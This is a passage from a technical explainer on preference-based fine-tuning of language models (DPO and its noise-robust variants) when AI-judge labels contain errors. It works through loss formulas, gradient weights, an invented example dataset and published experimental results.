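In the average, the coefficient of ℓ(−m) is −(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε) = 0, so that term drops out. The coefficient of ℓ(m) is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which cancels the divisor and leaves ℓ(m). The terms cancel only because the true flip rate equals the ε in the formula.

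The correction increases the variance of the loss. On a comparison with margin m, label flips give the robust loss a standard deviation of |m|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.6|m| when ε is 0.18 and 2.4|m| when ε is 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.4 times as many at 18% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

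The table gives each comparison's weight in the gradient when ε is 0.18. A margin of −3 means that the model assigns a high probability to the opposite label.

| Loss | Weight | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative | σ(−m) − ε | 0.77 | 0.32 | −0.13 |
| Robust | σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.23 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Exact likelihood | (1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m) / P(label) | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

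Robust DPO gives every label more weight than DPO does, including the wrong ones. It works by averaging over many labels, where the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones, but a network that memorises each label separately doesn't do that averaging. The weight also never falls below 0.28, so the robust loss on a single label has no minimum, and training keeps raising the margin on a memorised wrong label. The theory in *Provably Robust DPO* rules this out by assuming bounded parameters.

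### Both corrections on the invented dataset

Let q be the share of labels that favour the better response in a group of similar comparisons. Plain training fits a preference probability of q. Conservative DPO fits ε + (1 − 2ε)q, and robust DPO fits (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), or raises the margin without limit if that exceeds one. These two functions are inverses, and both map ½ to ½, so no ε below one half can change which response the model prefers.

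The results for the three groups with ε = 0.18 are below. The robust weights are the average coefficients on ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m), where m is the margin for the truly better response. A perfect correction would make them 1 and 0, respectively.

| Group | q | Plain margin | Smoothed target | Smoothed margin | Robust weights | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.788 | 1.31 | 1.20 and −0.20 | no limit |
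| Close | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.628 | 0.52 | 0.81 and 0.19 | 1.47 |
| Conflict | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.436 | −0.26 | 0.34 and 0.66 | −0.65 |

Smoothing shrinks all three margins. The unbiased correction overcorrects easy comparisons, where the assumed error rate is too high, and undercorrects close ones. Clean labels would also keep raising the margin on easy comparisons, but with a gradient that shrinks toward zero. Here the gradient never falls below 0.20, so only the learning rate, the number of steps or some other regularisation limits the margin.

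On conflict comparisons, the unbiased correction, robust DPO, makes the model more confident in the wrong verdict. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the model has a 1.7% chance of giving the better response after plain training, 0.2% after robust DPO and 7% after conservative DPO. All three methods favor the wrong response in the same 1,000 comparisons.

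Robust DPO also worsens the distortion in the earlier example, where a polite wrong answer outranked a correct one. The judge's labels are 95% right on tone and 70% right on correctness. As a result, the margin for tone now grows without limit, while the margin for correctness stops at 1.47.

Xu and colleagues object to conservative DPO because its ε does not depend on the individual comparison. The next section covers methods that estimate an error rate for each comparison.

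### Losses that need no rate

Some losses tolerate uniform noise without any estimate of ε. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) always equals the same constant K. Under a flip rate of f, its average is then

(1 − f) ℓ(m) + f ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2f) ℓ(m) + fK

If f is the same everywhere and below one half, this is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same model minimises both.

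*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to preference training. It studies the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^m), the unhinged loss 1 − m, and the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at m = −1 to 0 at m = 1 and is flat elsewhere. The ordinary logistic loss isn't symmetric, because ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) grows with the size of the margin.

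With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a symmetric loss provably ranks responses in the true order despite the noise. A correct ranking is also provably enough for the trained model to earn more true reward than its starting point. These results don't guarantee the best possible model, and they don't cover the size of reward differences. The sigmoid loss raises the margin without limit on both easy and close comparisons, so it discards information about how strongly people prefer one response.

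The factor 1 − 2f varies with the flip rate. It is negative for the conflict group, so a flexible model still learns the wrong verdict there. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes errors are unrelated to content, and that annotators are more likely to mislabel a pair when its responses are similar.

They also prove Liang and colleagues' point that different flip rates for the two positions reduce to one average rate. Their example is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's. But a learner could recognise GPT-4's style, which would make that noise instance-dependent.

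The sigmoid loss also weights examples differently from DPO's loss during training. Its gradient weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.05 at both −3 and +3. A label therefore has little influence when the model confidently disagrees with it. This limits the harm from wrong labels when the model is right, but it also slows the correction of confident mistakes. Liang and colleagues blend this loss with DPO's in ROPO, described in a later section.

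### Results with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by having GPT-2 Large continue the openings of IMDb film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, which scored positive reviews higher. They dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and trained on 10,000 comparisons. After 1,000 steps, mean reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, matching DPO trained on clean labels.

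Smoothing did better when a separate reward model was trained on the same noisy labels and then used for reinforcement learning. Mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction.

For Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, which contains an unknown amount of noise, the assumed error rate ε was set to 0.1 after four values were tried. Robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

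The results from Nishimori and colleagues are less favourable to robust DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, flipped some labels at random and gave robust DPO the true rate of added flips. GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's responses with reference responses. These are the win rates on UltraFeedback:

| Loss | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
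|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.2% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO | 60.4% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| Ramp | 61.2% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

Robust DPO never beat plain DPO by more than 0.1 points, either here or on the helpful-harmless data. The sigmoid loss led DPO by 5.2 points with 40% of the labels flipped, but it already led by 3.0 points without added noise. The sigmoid loss may suit this data better, or it may be less affected by errors already in the labels.

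Those existing errors might also explain why the two teams disagree about robust DPO, though neither team tested this. The film-review labels were clean by construction, so after flipping, the noise was uniform at the stated rate. Real preference data already contains errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, flipping a fifth of all labels at random brings the total to 35%, and robust DPO with an ε of 0.2 corrects for too little. The original errors are also unlikely to be uniform.

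### How much noise plain training tolerates

A correction is worth its extra variance only if plain training would fail. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) work out when plain training fails for DPO and two related losses. Their model has two kinds of prompts, which call for opposite one-token answers. The network represents each prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the embeddings for each kind of prompt form a cluster on a sphere. A concentration parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are, d is the number of dimensions, and N is the number of training examples.

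They prove that, early in training and with well-separated clusters, the share of wrong verdicts on new examples is at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), provided that

ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

for some constant C. The bound on wrong verdicts doesn't contain ε. Random flips do almost no harm until the rate gets near a threshold, and the threshold moves towards one half as the data grows. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponential factor is 0.02 when γ is 0.1 and below one in a million when γ is 0.2. For looser or less separated clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). Close to a flip rate of one half, errors rise roughly in a straight line towards chance.

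Im and Li found the same pattern when they trained Llama models to agree or disagree with statements about particular behaviours. They measured separation as the distance between the average embeddings of the two kinds of statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, separation was 18.3 for a behaviour about acausal trades and 5.1 for one about removing safety precautions, and accuracy on the first held up at higher flip rates. The instruction-tuned version had wider separation on both behaviours and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model had narrower separation and tolerated less. Im and Li therefore suggest measuring separation in the model to be trained before deciding whether to use a noise-aware loss.

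They also expect the theorem to hold when each example has its own flip rate and ε is set to the average, but they don't prove this. It is safe to assume only if the flip rates are unrelated to the content. Their model has one boundary between two clusters, so it can't represent a separate region where most labels are wrong, such as the invented conflict group.

### Soft labels from the judge

A judge's own probabilities offer a different number for each comparison at no extra cost. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares two ways of training on them. If p is the judge's probability for the response it prefers, the losses are

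soft conservative loss = p ℓ(m) + (1 − p) ℓ(−m)

geometric loss = ℓ((2p − 1) m)

The soft conservative loss pulls the margin towards log(p/(1 − p)), so a comparison with p = 0.5 pulls the margin towards zero. The geometric loss shrinks the gradient instead, so a comparison with p = 0.5 has no effect. At the start of training, the gradient's weight is 0.45 when p is 0.95 and 0.05 when p is 0.55.

This down-weighting slows learning on doubtful comparisons, but if the model can fit a group separately and training runs to convergence, the margin settles at log((1 − f)/f)/(2p − 1), which is larger than plain DPO's. The benefit comes from stopping early, or from features that the doubtful comparisons share with more heavily weighted ones.

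In the experiments, PaLM 2-L labeled the comparisons, with its probabilities averaged over both orders of each pair, and a smaller PaLM 2 model learned from the labels. The table shows how often the smaller model's plans for everyday tasks beat PaLM 2-L's own when some of the training labels were flipped at random.

| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
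| Conservative, soft labels | 76.0% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 70.6% |
| Geometric, soft labels | 85.5% | 84.3% | 82.8% | 81.1% |

The geometric loss won in every setting, but its lead over DPO shrank from 2.3 points without flipped labels to between 1.3 and 1.5 with them. So it seems slightly better here overall, but not more tolerant of noise. Each setting was run only once, and PaLM 2-L both labeled the data and judged the results. PaLM 2-L agreed with people on 81.3% of test comparisons.

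The soft conservative loss did worst at generating plans, even though it was the best on average at predicting labels, including for pairs from unfamiliar models. The paper's explanation is that smoothing fits the distribution of labels accurately, while text generation needs the single most likely response to be a good one. This explanation fits the film-review results, where smoothing helped a separate reward model and hurt DPO. Another possible reason is that DPO and its conservative version used the same β. Smoothing shrinks the margins, so at the same β the model stays closer to its starting point.

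Soft labels can offset labeling errors only if the judge's probability tracks its error rate. In the relevance experiment by Yu and colleagues, judges were almost as confident when wrong as when right. At Gemma-3-4B's average confidence levels, the geometric loss would scale down wrong labels by only about 3% more than right ones.

Averaging over both response orders helps with position bias. If a judge gives 97% to whichever response comes first, the average is 50% and the comparison gets no weight. But if the judge confidently prefers a polished wrong answer in both orders, the label keeps its full weight.

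A judge can't be calibrated on comparisons where most of its verdicts are wrong, because the probability it assigns to its own verdict is never below one half. Its verdicts on the invented conflict comparisons, for example, are right only 40% of the time. Soft labels can at most bring the weight of such comparisons close to zero.

To check this, an auditor can group the audited comparisons by p and use the reference labels already bought to measure the error rate in each group. If labels with a p of about 0.7 are wrong about 30% of the time, the soft labels are worth using.

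### Choosing ε from an audit

One error rate is good enough when the stratified audit finds similar flip rates in every group, all well below one half. That might happen if most errors have a cause unrelated to content, such as a parsing bug that occasionally swaps the two responses. The right ε is then the average of the group flip rates, weighted by group size. If the data is well separated and the rate is low enough, plain DPO may need no correction.

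If the rates differ, robust DPO overcorrects every group whose flip rate is below ε, so setting ε near the lowest group's rate is safer than setting it at the average. With ε at 0.05, the robust weights are 1 and 0 for easy comparisons, 0.72 and 0.28 for close ones, and 0.39 and 0.61 for conflict ones. No group is overcorrected, but the correction adds only 0.06 to each gradient weight, so the result hardly differs from plain DPO.

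This may be why Chowdhury and colleagues got their best results on the helpful-harmless data with an ε of 0.1, the lowest value they tried, even though Im and Li cite noise estimates of 25% or more for that dataset.

Smoothing's ε has to be chosen differently because it acts as a cap on the margin: 2.94 at ε = 0.05, 2.20 at 0.1 and 0.85 at 0.3. Developers can try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out comparisons.

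Those held-out comparisons need reference labels, because tuning on the judge's own labels would select the worse of two models in the invented dataset. A model that is right about every comparison scores 82% against those noisy labels, because it disagrees with all 1,800 errors. A model that gets every conflict comparison wrong and the rest right scores 84%, because it agrees with 600 of the conflict labels instead of 400.

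If the audit finds a group with a flip rate above one half, no choice of ε will correct that group's labels. The developer has to relabel or remove the group before choosing ε for the resulting dataset.

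## Estimating an error rate for each comparison

An assumed rate of 18% is wrong for every group in the invented dataset, so the developer could instead give each comparison its own rate, ε(x). The developer doesn't know these rates, and most methods estimate them from the same labels they are trying to correct. This requires another judgment about which labels are wrong, which can come from the model in training or from other labelers.

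### Flipping-aware DPO

Xu and colleagues build their two-step model of labeling into DPO. Let p = σ(m) be the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded winner, where m is its margin. The probability of the recorded label and the loss are then

P(label) = (1 − ε(x)) p + ε(x) (1 − p)

loss = −log P(label)

This is the exact likelihood from the single-rate methods, except that the rate now varies. A logistic regression supplies it:

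ε(x) = σ(ω · h(x) + ω₀)

Here h(x) is a list of six features, ω holds their weights and ω₀ is a constant. The features come in three pairs, each consisting of an average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them:

- **Length.** Long responses take more effort to compare.
- **Perplexity.** This measures how improbable the model in training finds the text. Improbable text is often hard to read.
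- **Reward.** This is the score that the model in training implicitly gives each response, so the difference is the size of the margin.

Training starts with a warm-up on the plain DPO loss. It then alternates between updating ω for some batches with the language model fixed and updating the language model with ω fixed. The whole procedure takes one pass through the data.

The warm-up is necessary because an untrained model's margin is 0 on every comparison. That makes p equal to ½, so P(label) is ½ whatever ε(x) is, and the flip model gets no training signal. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 77.0% to 85.0% without the warm-up and 96.8% to 98.6% with it, depending on the number of batches in each phase.

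### How the estimated rate changes the gradient

Each comparison's weight in the gradient is

weight = (1 − 2ε) p (1 − p) / P(label)

A positive weight pushes the model towards the recorded winner, and a negative weight pushes it away.

| Assumed rate | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
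| 0.60 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

If the flip model correctly estimates a rate of 0.6 for a conflict comparison in the invented dataset, then at a margin of 0, p is 0.5, P(label) is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the weight is (1 − 1.2) × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = −0.1. Because the weight is negative, the 600 wrong labels among the 1,000 conflict labels push the model towards the better response and the 400 correct ones push it towards the worse one, for a net push of 200 × 0.1 = 20 in the right direction. Plain DPO gives each of these labels a weight of 0.5, for a net push of 200 × 0.5 = 100 in the wrong direction.

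A flexible model given the correct rate for every group would learn the right verdict on all 10,000 comparisons, which is impossible with any single rate below one half. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if the flip rates are correct and none is exactly one half, their loss has the same minimiser as the plain loss on clean labels.

### Results with simulated flips

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on UltraFeedback after flipping up to 40% of the dataset's labels. The first number in each cell below is accuracy, the share of unflipped test comparisons in which the model ranks the recorded winner higher. The second is the win rate of the trained model's responses against those of the model it started from, as judged by another language model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

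| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 / 67.0 | 61.8 / 60.1 | 58.6 / 56.4 | 55.4 / 64.7 | 51.9 / 64.4 |
| SimPO | 63.6 / 62.6 | 63.7 / 51.2 | 57.8 / 56.5 | 55.5 / 54.9 | 51.8 / 55.8 |
| ROPO | 70.8 / 66.8 | 64.9 / 66.9 | 58.9 / 65.6 | 55.2 / 64.4 | 54.1 / 67.3 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2 / 66.7 | 62.6 / 67.8 | 59.0 / 66.1 | 56.7 / 66.6 | 53.9 / 67.1 |
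| Robust DPO | 70.1 / 65.6 | 65.9 / 56.7 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 56.9 / 57.9 | 47.7 / 57.8 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 73.1 / 66.9 | 67.2 / 68.5 | 69.8 / 66.9 | 71.0 / 69.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |

In this experiment, accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to the quality of a model's responses. When 40% of the labels are flipped, flipping-aware DPO is 16.7 points more accurate than the next best method, but its win rate is only 2.6 points higher. At the same noise level, the model trained with plain DPO is barely better than chance at picking the preferred response, yet its responses beat those of the starting model 64% of the time.

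The gains in win rate are larger in the next table, which shows results at 40% flips for Pythia-1B on HH_Golden and for two larger models on UltraFeedback. The chosen and rejected responses in HH_Golden are easy to tell apart.

| Method | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6 / 26.9 | 65.0 / 56.1 | 62.1 / 35.4 |
| SimPO | 60.9 / 27.5 | 57.1 / 39.0 | 63.8 / 45.0 |
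| ROPO | 62.0 / 49.2 | 66.6 / 50.3 | 64.4 / 36.4 |
| Conservative DPO | 60.9 / 49.1 | 65.7 / 56.1 | 63.2 / 34.6 |
| Robust DPO | 56.8 / 54.1 | 64.0 / 55.9 | 63.1 / 36.7 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 98.8 / 78.6 | 78.9 / 68.5 | 78.5 / 59.0 |

### Why this noise was easy to learn

Xu and colleagues created the flips with the same kind of logistic model that later estimates them. They adjusted the model until the desired share of comparisons had a flip probability of at least 0.8, then flipped those comparisons. For a learner that has access to the features involved, each comparison's flip rate is therefore either 1 or 0.

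The experiment therefore tests a large region where most labels are wrong, and plain DPO seems to have learned the reversed preferences there. Its accuracy without added flips is 68.2%. If it kept that accuracy on 60% of test comparisons and reversed every choice on the other 40%, it would score 0.6 × 68.2 + 0.4 × 31.8 = 53.6%, close to the observed 51.9%. The same calculation for HH_Golden gives 59.8%, and the observed accuracy is 58.6%.

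In these tests, Xu and colleagues gave the estimator only the length features, to imitate the mismatch between a real labeler and any model of its errors. But the estimated rates still clearly separated flipped comparisons from unflipped ones, so the flips must have been predictable from length. A real judge's errors are unlikely to follow length so closely.

The experiment also provides little evidence about close comparisons, because Xu and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less before flipping any labels. This cut the training set from 61,100 comparisons to 42,400. The method also learns least from close comparisons, because the gradient that trains the flip model contains the factor 1 − 2p, so comparisons on which the language model has no clear preference contribute almost nothing.

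The flip model also cannot describe a judge that favours long responses. Such a judge errs mainly when the shorter response is better, but all six features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so the estimated error rate is the same whether the label favours the longer response or the shorter one.

The results without added flips are the closest to real AI labeling, since they use UltraFeedback's own labels and all six features. In those results, flipping-aware DPO was 4.8 points more accurate than DPO, but the two had almost identical win rates. The test labels come from the same source as the training labels and cover only pairs with wide score gaps, so the higher accuracy could partly reflect better imitation of the labeler.

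### Is the judge wrong, or the model?

Suppose we replace ε with 1 − ε and p with 1 − p in the formula for P(label). The two terms change places and their sum stays the same:

(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) = ε (1 − p) + (1 − ε) p

Every explanation of the labels therefore has an alternative that fits equally well, in which the model's preferences are reversed and the judge is wrong where it was right. The logistic form of ε(x) doesn't prevent this, because changing the signs of ω and ω₀ turns ε into exactly 1 − ε, at least when the features are lengths, which don't depend on the language model.

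Mirroring the whole invented dataset would mean the judge is wrong 82% of the time, which any small audit would rule out. Mirroring only the conflict group is harder to detect. The judge would then be wrong on 40% of conflict comparisons instead of 60%, and on 16% of the dataset instead of 18%. A random audit of 600 comparisons estimates the overall error rate with a standard error of 1.6 points, which is too large to reliably tell these two explanations apart.

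In practice, the language model's opinion after the warm-up decides which explanation training finds. Suppose it gives the better response in a conflict comparison a probability of p′. The flip model then looks for the rate at which 40% of labels would favour that response:

| p′ after the warm-up | Best-fitting ε | What the fit implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | Most labels are wrong |
| 0.4 | 0 | Every label is right |
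| 0.2 | 0.33 | A third of the labels are wrong |

In the first row, the gradient reverses and training moves towards the right verdict. This happens only if the model learns enough from the easy comparisons to predict the right verdict on the conflict comparisons that the judge got wrong. In the second row, the model has fitted the labels, so there is no disagreement for the flip model to explain. In the third row, the model has become more confident than the labels justify, and the flip model accounts for the difference by treating correct labels as errors.

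The warm-up in the simulated tests probably led to something like the first row, because the model learned what makes a response good from the unflipped comparisons, and the same standard applied to the flipped ones. A preference for polished wrong answers may be harder to correct. If the more polished response is usually also the better one in the easy comparisons, the model will learn during the warm-up to favor polish.

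The proofs also don't cover a method that starts with neither correct flip rates nor correct preferences. The proof that training finds the right preferences assumes the flip rates are correct, and the proof that the flip model converges to the right rates assumes the preferences are correct.

### One reliability for each labeler

Other methods estimate an error rate for each labeler instead of each comparison. They use expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating which labels are right and refitting the model to those estimates.

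Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each labeler k a reliability η_k, the probability that its label is correct. Each training step has three parts:

1. Estimate the probability w that each label is correct: w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
2. Train the language model on the loss −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p).
3. Move each labeler's reliability a little towards the average w of its labels in the current batch.

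A label with a reliability of 0.82 gets w = 0.82 at a margin of 0. At a margin of +3, w rises to 0.99, and at −3 it falls to 0.18, so the loss mostly treats the label as reversed.

The value of w differs between comparisons, but it depends only on the model's margin and the labeler's reliability. For a margin of −3, the gradient weight w − p is 0.185 − 0.047 = 0.138. The exact likelihood with a single assumed rate of 0.18 gives the same weight. So when one judge supplies all the labels, RE-PO is a single-rate method that estimates the rate instead of assuming a value.

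That estimate can be far from the judge's average accuracy. Suppose a flexible model can recognise the three groups in the invented dataset. With a reliability of 0.95, it can reproduce the proportions of labels exactly by giving the better response a probability of 1 in the easy group, 0.72 in the close group and 0.39 in the conflict group. A reliability of 0.82 can't fit the easy group, where 95% of labels are for the better response, because it allows at most 82% to be for either response. The best-fitting reliability is therefore at least 0.95, although the judge is right only 82% of the time, and the model still rates the worse response higher in the conflict group.

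Cao, Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true reliability if the language model already matches the true preferences. When they added random noise to UltraFeedback, the estimates closely tracked agreement with GPT-4o's labels. But this noise didn't depend on how difficult a comparison was, so one number per labeler was enough to describe it.

The main RE-PO experiments also used one reliability value for the whole dataset, because the data didn't identify the labelers. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B trained with DPO from 28.5% to 35.5%. That was with the best settings tried. Other starting reliabilities or update speeds gave between 30.1% and 33.4%, so a developer who can't tune on the benchmark should expect a smaller gain.

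Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, introduce RGPO, which compares labelers with one another before training starts. It needs several labels per comparison. Each labeler has a table of nine probabilities, one for every combination of the true verdict (A, B or tie) and the recorded one. Expectation-maximization alternates between two steps:

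- Given the tables, it estimates the probability of each true verdict by combining all the labels on a comparison.
- Given those probabilities, it recalculates how often each labeler gives each answer.

A labeler's reliability is the average of its three probabilities of answering correctly. RGPO drops comparisons whose most likely verdict is a tie and gives each remaining comparison more weight when reliable labelers agree on it. The weighting is mild: with equally reliable labelers and the scaling used in the main comparison, a 3–2 split gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88.

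The results are mostly positive but uneven. Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two sets of human labels, including MultiPref. On MultiPref, adding RGPO to DPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.6% to 38.3%. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it raised Llama's score from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

Most of the AlpacaEval gain came from the estimated verdicts, since the score was still 37.5% without the weighting step. These verdicts raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from 12% to 29%, so removing contested comparisons may explain part of the improvement. Dropping the comparisons on which annotators reported the least confidence was less effective, at 36.1%.

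Huang and colleagues argue that their reliability scores account for difficulty, so that someone who labels many ambiguous comparisons won't be scored as unreliable. The tie category partly does this, but the model has no other term for difficulty. A labeler assigned only easy comparisons could be right 95% of the time, while an equally skilled labeler assigned only close ones could be right 70% of the time. The model would have to treat most of that gap as a difference in reliability.

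### Adding difficulty to the model

Crowdsourcing researchers addressed this problem in 2009 with a model called GLAD. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for AI annotators when some items are inherently harder than others. GLAD gives each labeler an ability and each item a difficulty:

P(label is correct) = σ(ability × ease), where ease is positive and falls as difficulty rises

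For a judge with an ability of 1, an ease of 2.94 gives the easy group's 95% accuracy, and an ease of 0.85 gives the close group's 70%. No permitted ease gives the conflict group's 40%, because the accuracy of a labeler with positive ability approaches 50% as items get harder but never falls below it. GLAD can therefore describe comparisons on which a judge is close to guessing, but not those on which it is wrong more than half the time.

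Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, is more flexible. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, makes the chance of a correct answer σ(ability − difficulty), which drops below one half when difficulty exceeds ability. Examiners can fit the model because they have an answer key. Without one, they could not tell whether most candidates had answered a question correctly or incorrectly.

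Recent versions for AI judges make up for the lack of an answer key by assuming that every judge tends to be right. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) gives each response a hidden quality and each judge a sensitivity to that quality. It requires the sensitivity to be positive, so no judge can tend to score better responses lower. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a similar parameter to measure how closely a judge follows the ranking learned from all the judges, which may differ from the correct ranking.

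These models bring modest practical gains. Ahn tested several ways of combining five judges' ratings of 1,600 news summaries. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.521 for a plain average, 0.545 for GLAD and 0.556 for AGORA. On a set of translations, the correlations were 0.416, 0.419 and 0.426, in the same order.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, come closer to an error estimate for each comparison. They model the log-odds that judge j gives to response A on item i:

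log-odds = a_j × q_i + b_j + (effect of the judging conditions)

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference, a_j is the judge's sensitivity to it and b_j is the judge's general lean towards A. The conditions include the order of the responses and the strictness of the rubric. Once fitted, the model predicts each judge's verdict on an item from the other judges' verdicts. An item gets a high risk score if the predictions are close to 50:50, if judges are unsure or their verdicts differ from the predicted ones, or if the model predicts that verdicts will change with the conditions.

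On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong 34.3% of the time. In the half with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong 19.5% of the time. When the half was chosen by the uncertainty of the judges' average probability instead, the error rate was 22.9%. The risk score also flagged some errors that a vote count would miss. In one comparison, all the judges chose the wrong response, but the comparison ranked at the top for sensitivity to the judging conditions.

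Ba and colleagues describe q_i as a consensus, so an error that every judge makes confidently under all conditions still looks safe. Their score is also a relative ranking, so 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of error. To use it as ε(x), a developer would have to measure the error rate at different score levels against reference labels.

Difficulty estimates from human labelers can't be used instead, because Cong and colleagues found almost no relation between the summaries that people find hard to rate and those that AI judges find hard. *BayesJudge* (2026) combines human and AI labels more cautiously. It assigns each human rater a table of error probabilities and each AI judge a position bias. It also gives each item a separate term for ties and ambiguity, so a close comparison doesn't have to count as evidence that a labeler is unreliable.

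### Fitting the rates to reference labels

The auditor knows which labels are wrong in the stratified audit's 600 comparisons, so a logistic regression fitted to them can estimate the error rate from features of each comparison, without relying on the language model's output. This removes the mirror-image problem wherever the audit has enough data.

The regression can also model a judge that prefers long responses. Because the reference labels show which response is actually better, it can estimate one flip rate for comparisons where the shorter response is better and another for those where the longer one is. Training can then use the earlier formula with two flip rates, replacing η with the model's probability p.

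When the two error rates are equal, an estimate only has to fall on the correct side of 50% to produce the right verdict. In the invented conflict group, the stratified audit's 95% interval runs from 53% to 67%. Training with any rate in that range leads a flexible model to prefer the better response, and the choice of rate affects only the model's confidence. The random audit's interval starts at 48%, and training with that rate would make the model confidently wrong on all 1,000 comparisons.

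## Removing or down-weighting suspect comparisons

A developer can also look for individual labels that seem wrong, then delete them or reduce their weight. Without reference labels, the developer has to check each label against the rest of the data. A label is suspect if a partly trained model predicts the opposite preference, or if similar comparisons have the opposite label. Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions, so an isolated wrong label usually has a high loss partway through training.

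### Filtering by loss

ROPO, the method by Liang and colleagues, drops the 20% of comparisons with the largest loss after each round of training and continues training on the rest.

The DPO loss is a poor basis for this filter when preferences are close. Suppose 60% of people prefer the better response and 30% of labels flip. A model fully trained on such labels would give the better response a probability of only 54%. If a partly trained model is off by 4 points, a correct label can have as high a loss as a wrong one. ROPO therefore adds α times the sigmoid loss to DPO's loss and rescales the sum, which gives each comparison this weight in the gradient:

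weight = 4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−m) × (1 + ασ(m))

ROPO gives the most weight to comparisons on which the model has no clear preference. With α = 14, the main setting, its weight is 0.39 at a margin of −3, 1.00 at 0 and 0.17 at +3, whereas plain DPO's weights at those margins are 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05.

When labels in the TL;DR summarization dataset were randomly flipped, 60% of the comparisons that ROPO's filter removed had wrong labels, compared with about 34% when the filter used the DPO loss instead. To avoid losing the prompts of removed comparisons, ROPO samples new responses to them from the model and pairs these with the original responses. It assumes that the original response is better and adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the training data.

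Filtering contributes less to ROPO's improvement over DPO than the new loss does. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 82.7% with DPO, 86.3% with ROPO's loss, and 88.1% with both the loss and filtering. Without added flips, the loss and filtering together reached 89.4%, slightly below DPO's 90.6%. Adding resampled pairs raised ROPO's win rate to 91.1%.

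### Reducing the weight instead

Dr.DPO, a common baseline in this literature, weights each comparison in proportion to e^(−loss/β′), where β′ is a setting. If β′ is 1, a comparison with a margin of −3 gets about a twentieth of the weight of one with a margin of +3. The name refers to distributionally robust optimization, which prepares a model for data that differ somewhat from the training set.

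Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the same idea to the label alone. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label q, the judge's probability that response A is better, and replaces it with the value that most contradicts the model's current view:

- q + √(ρq(1 − q)), capped at 1, if the model prefers B
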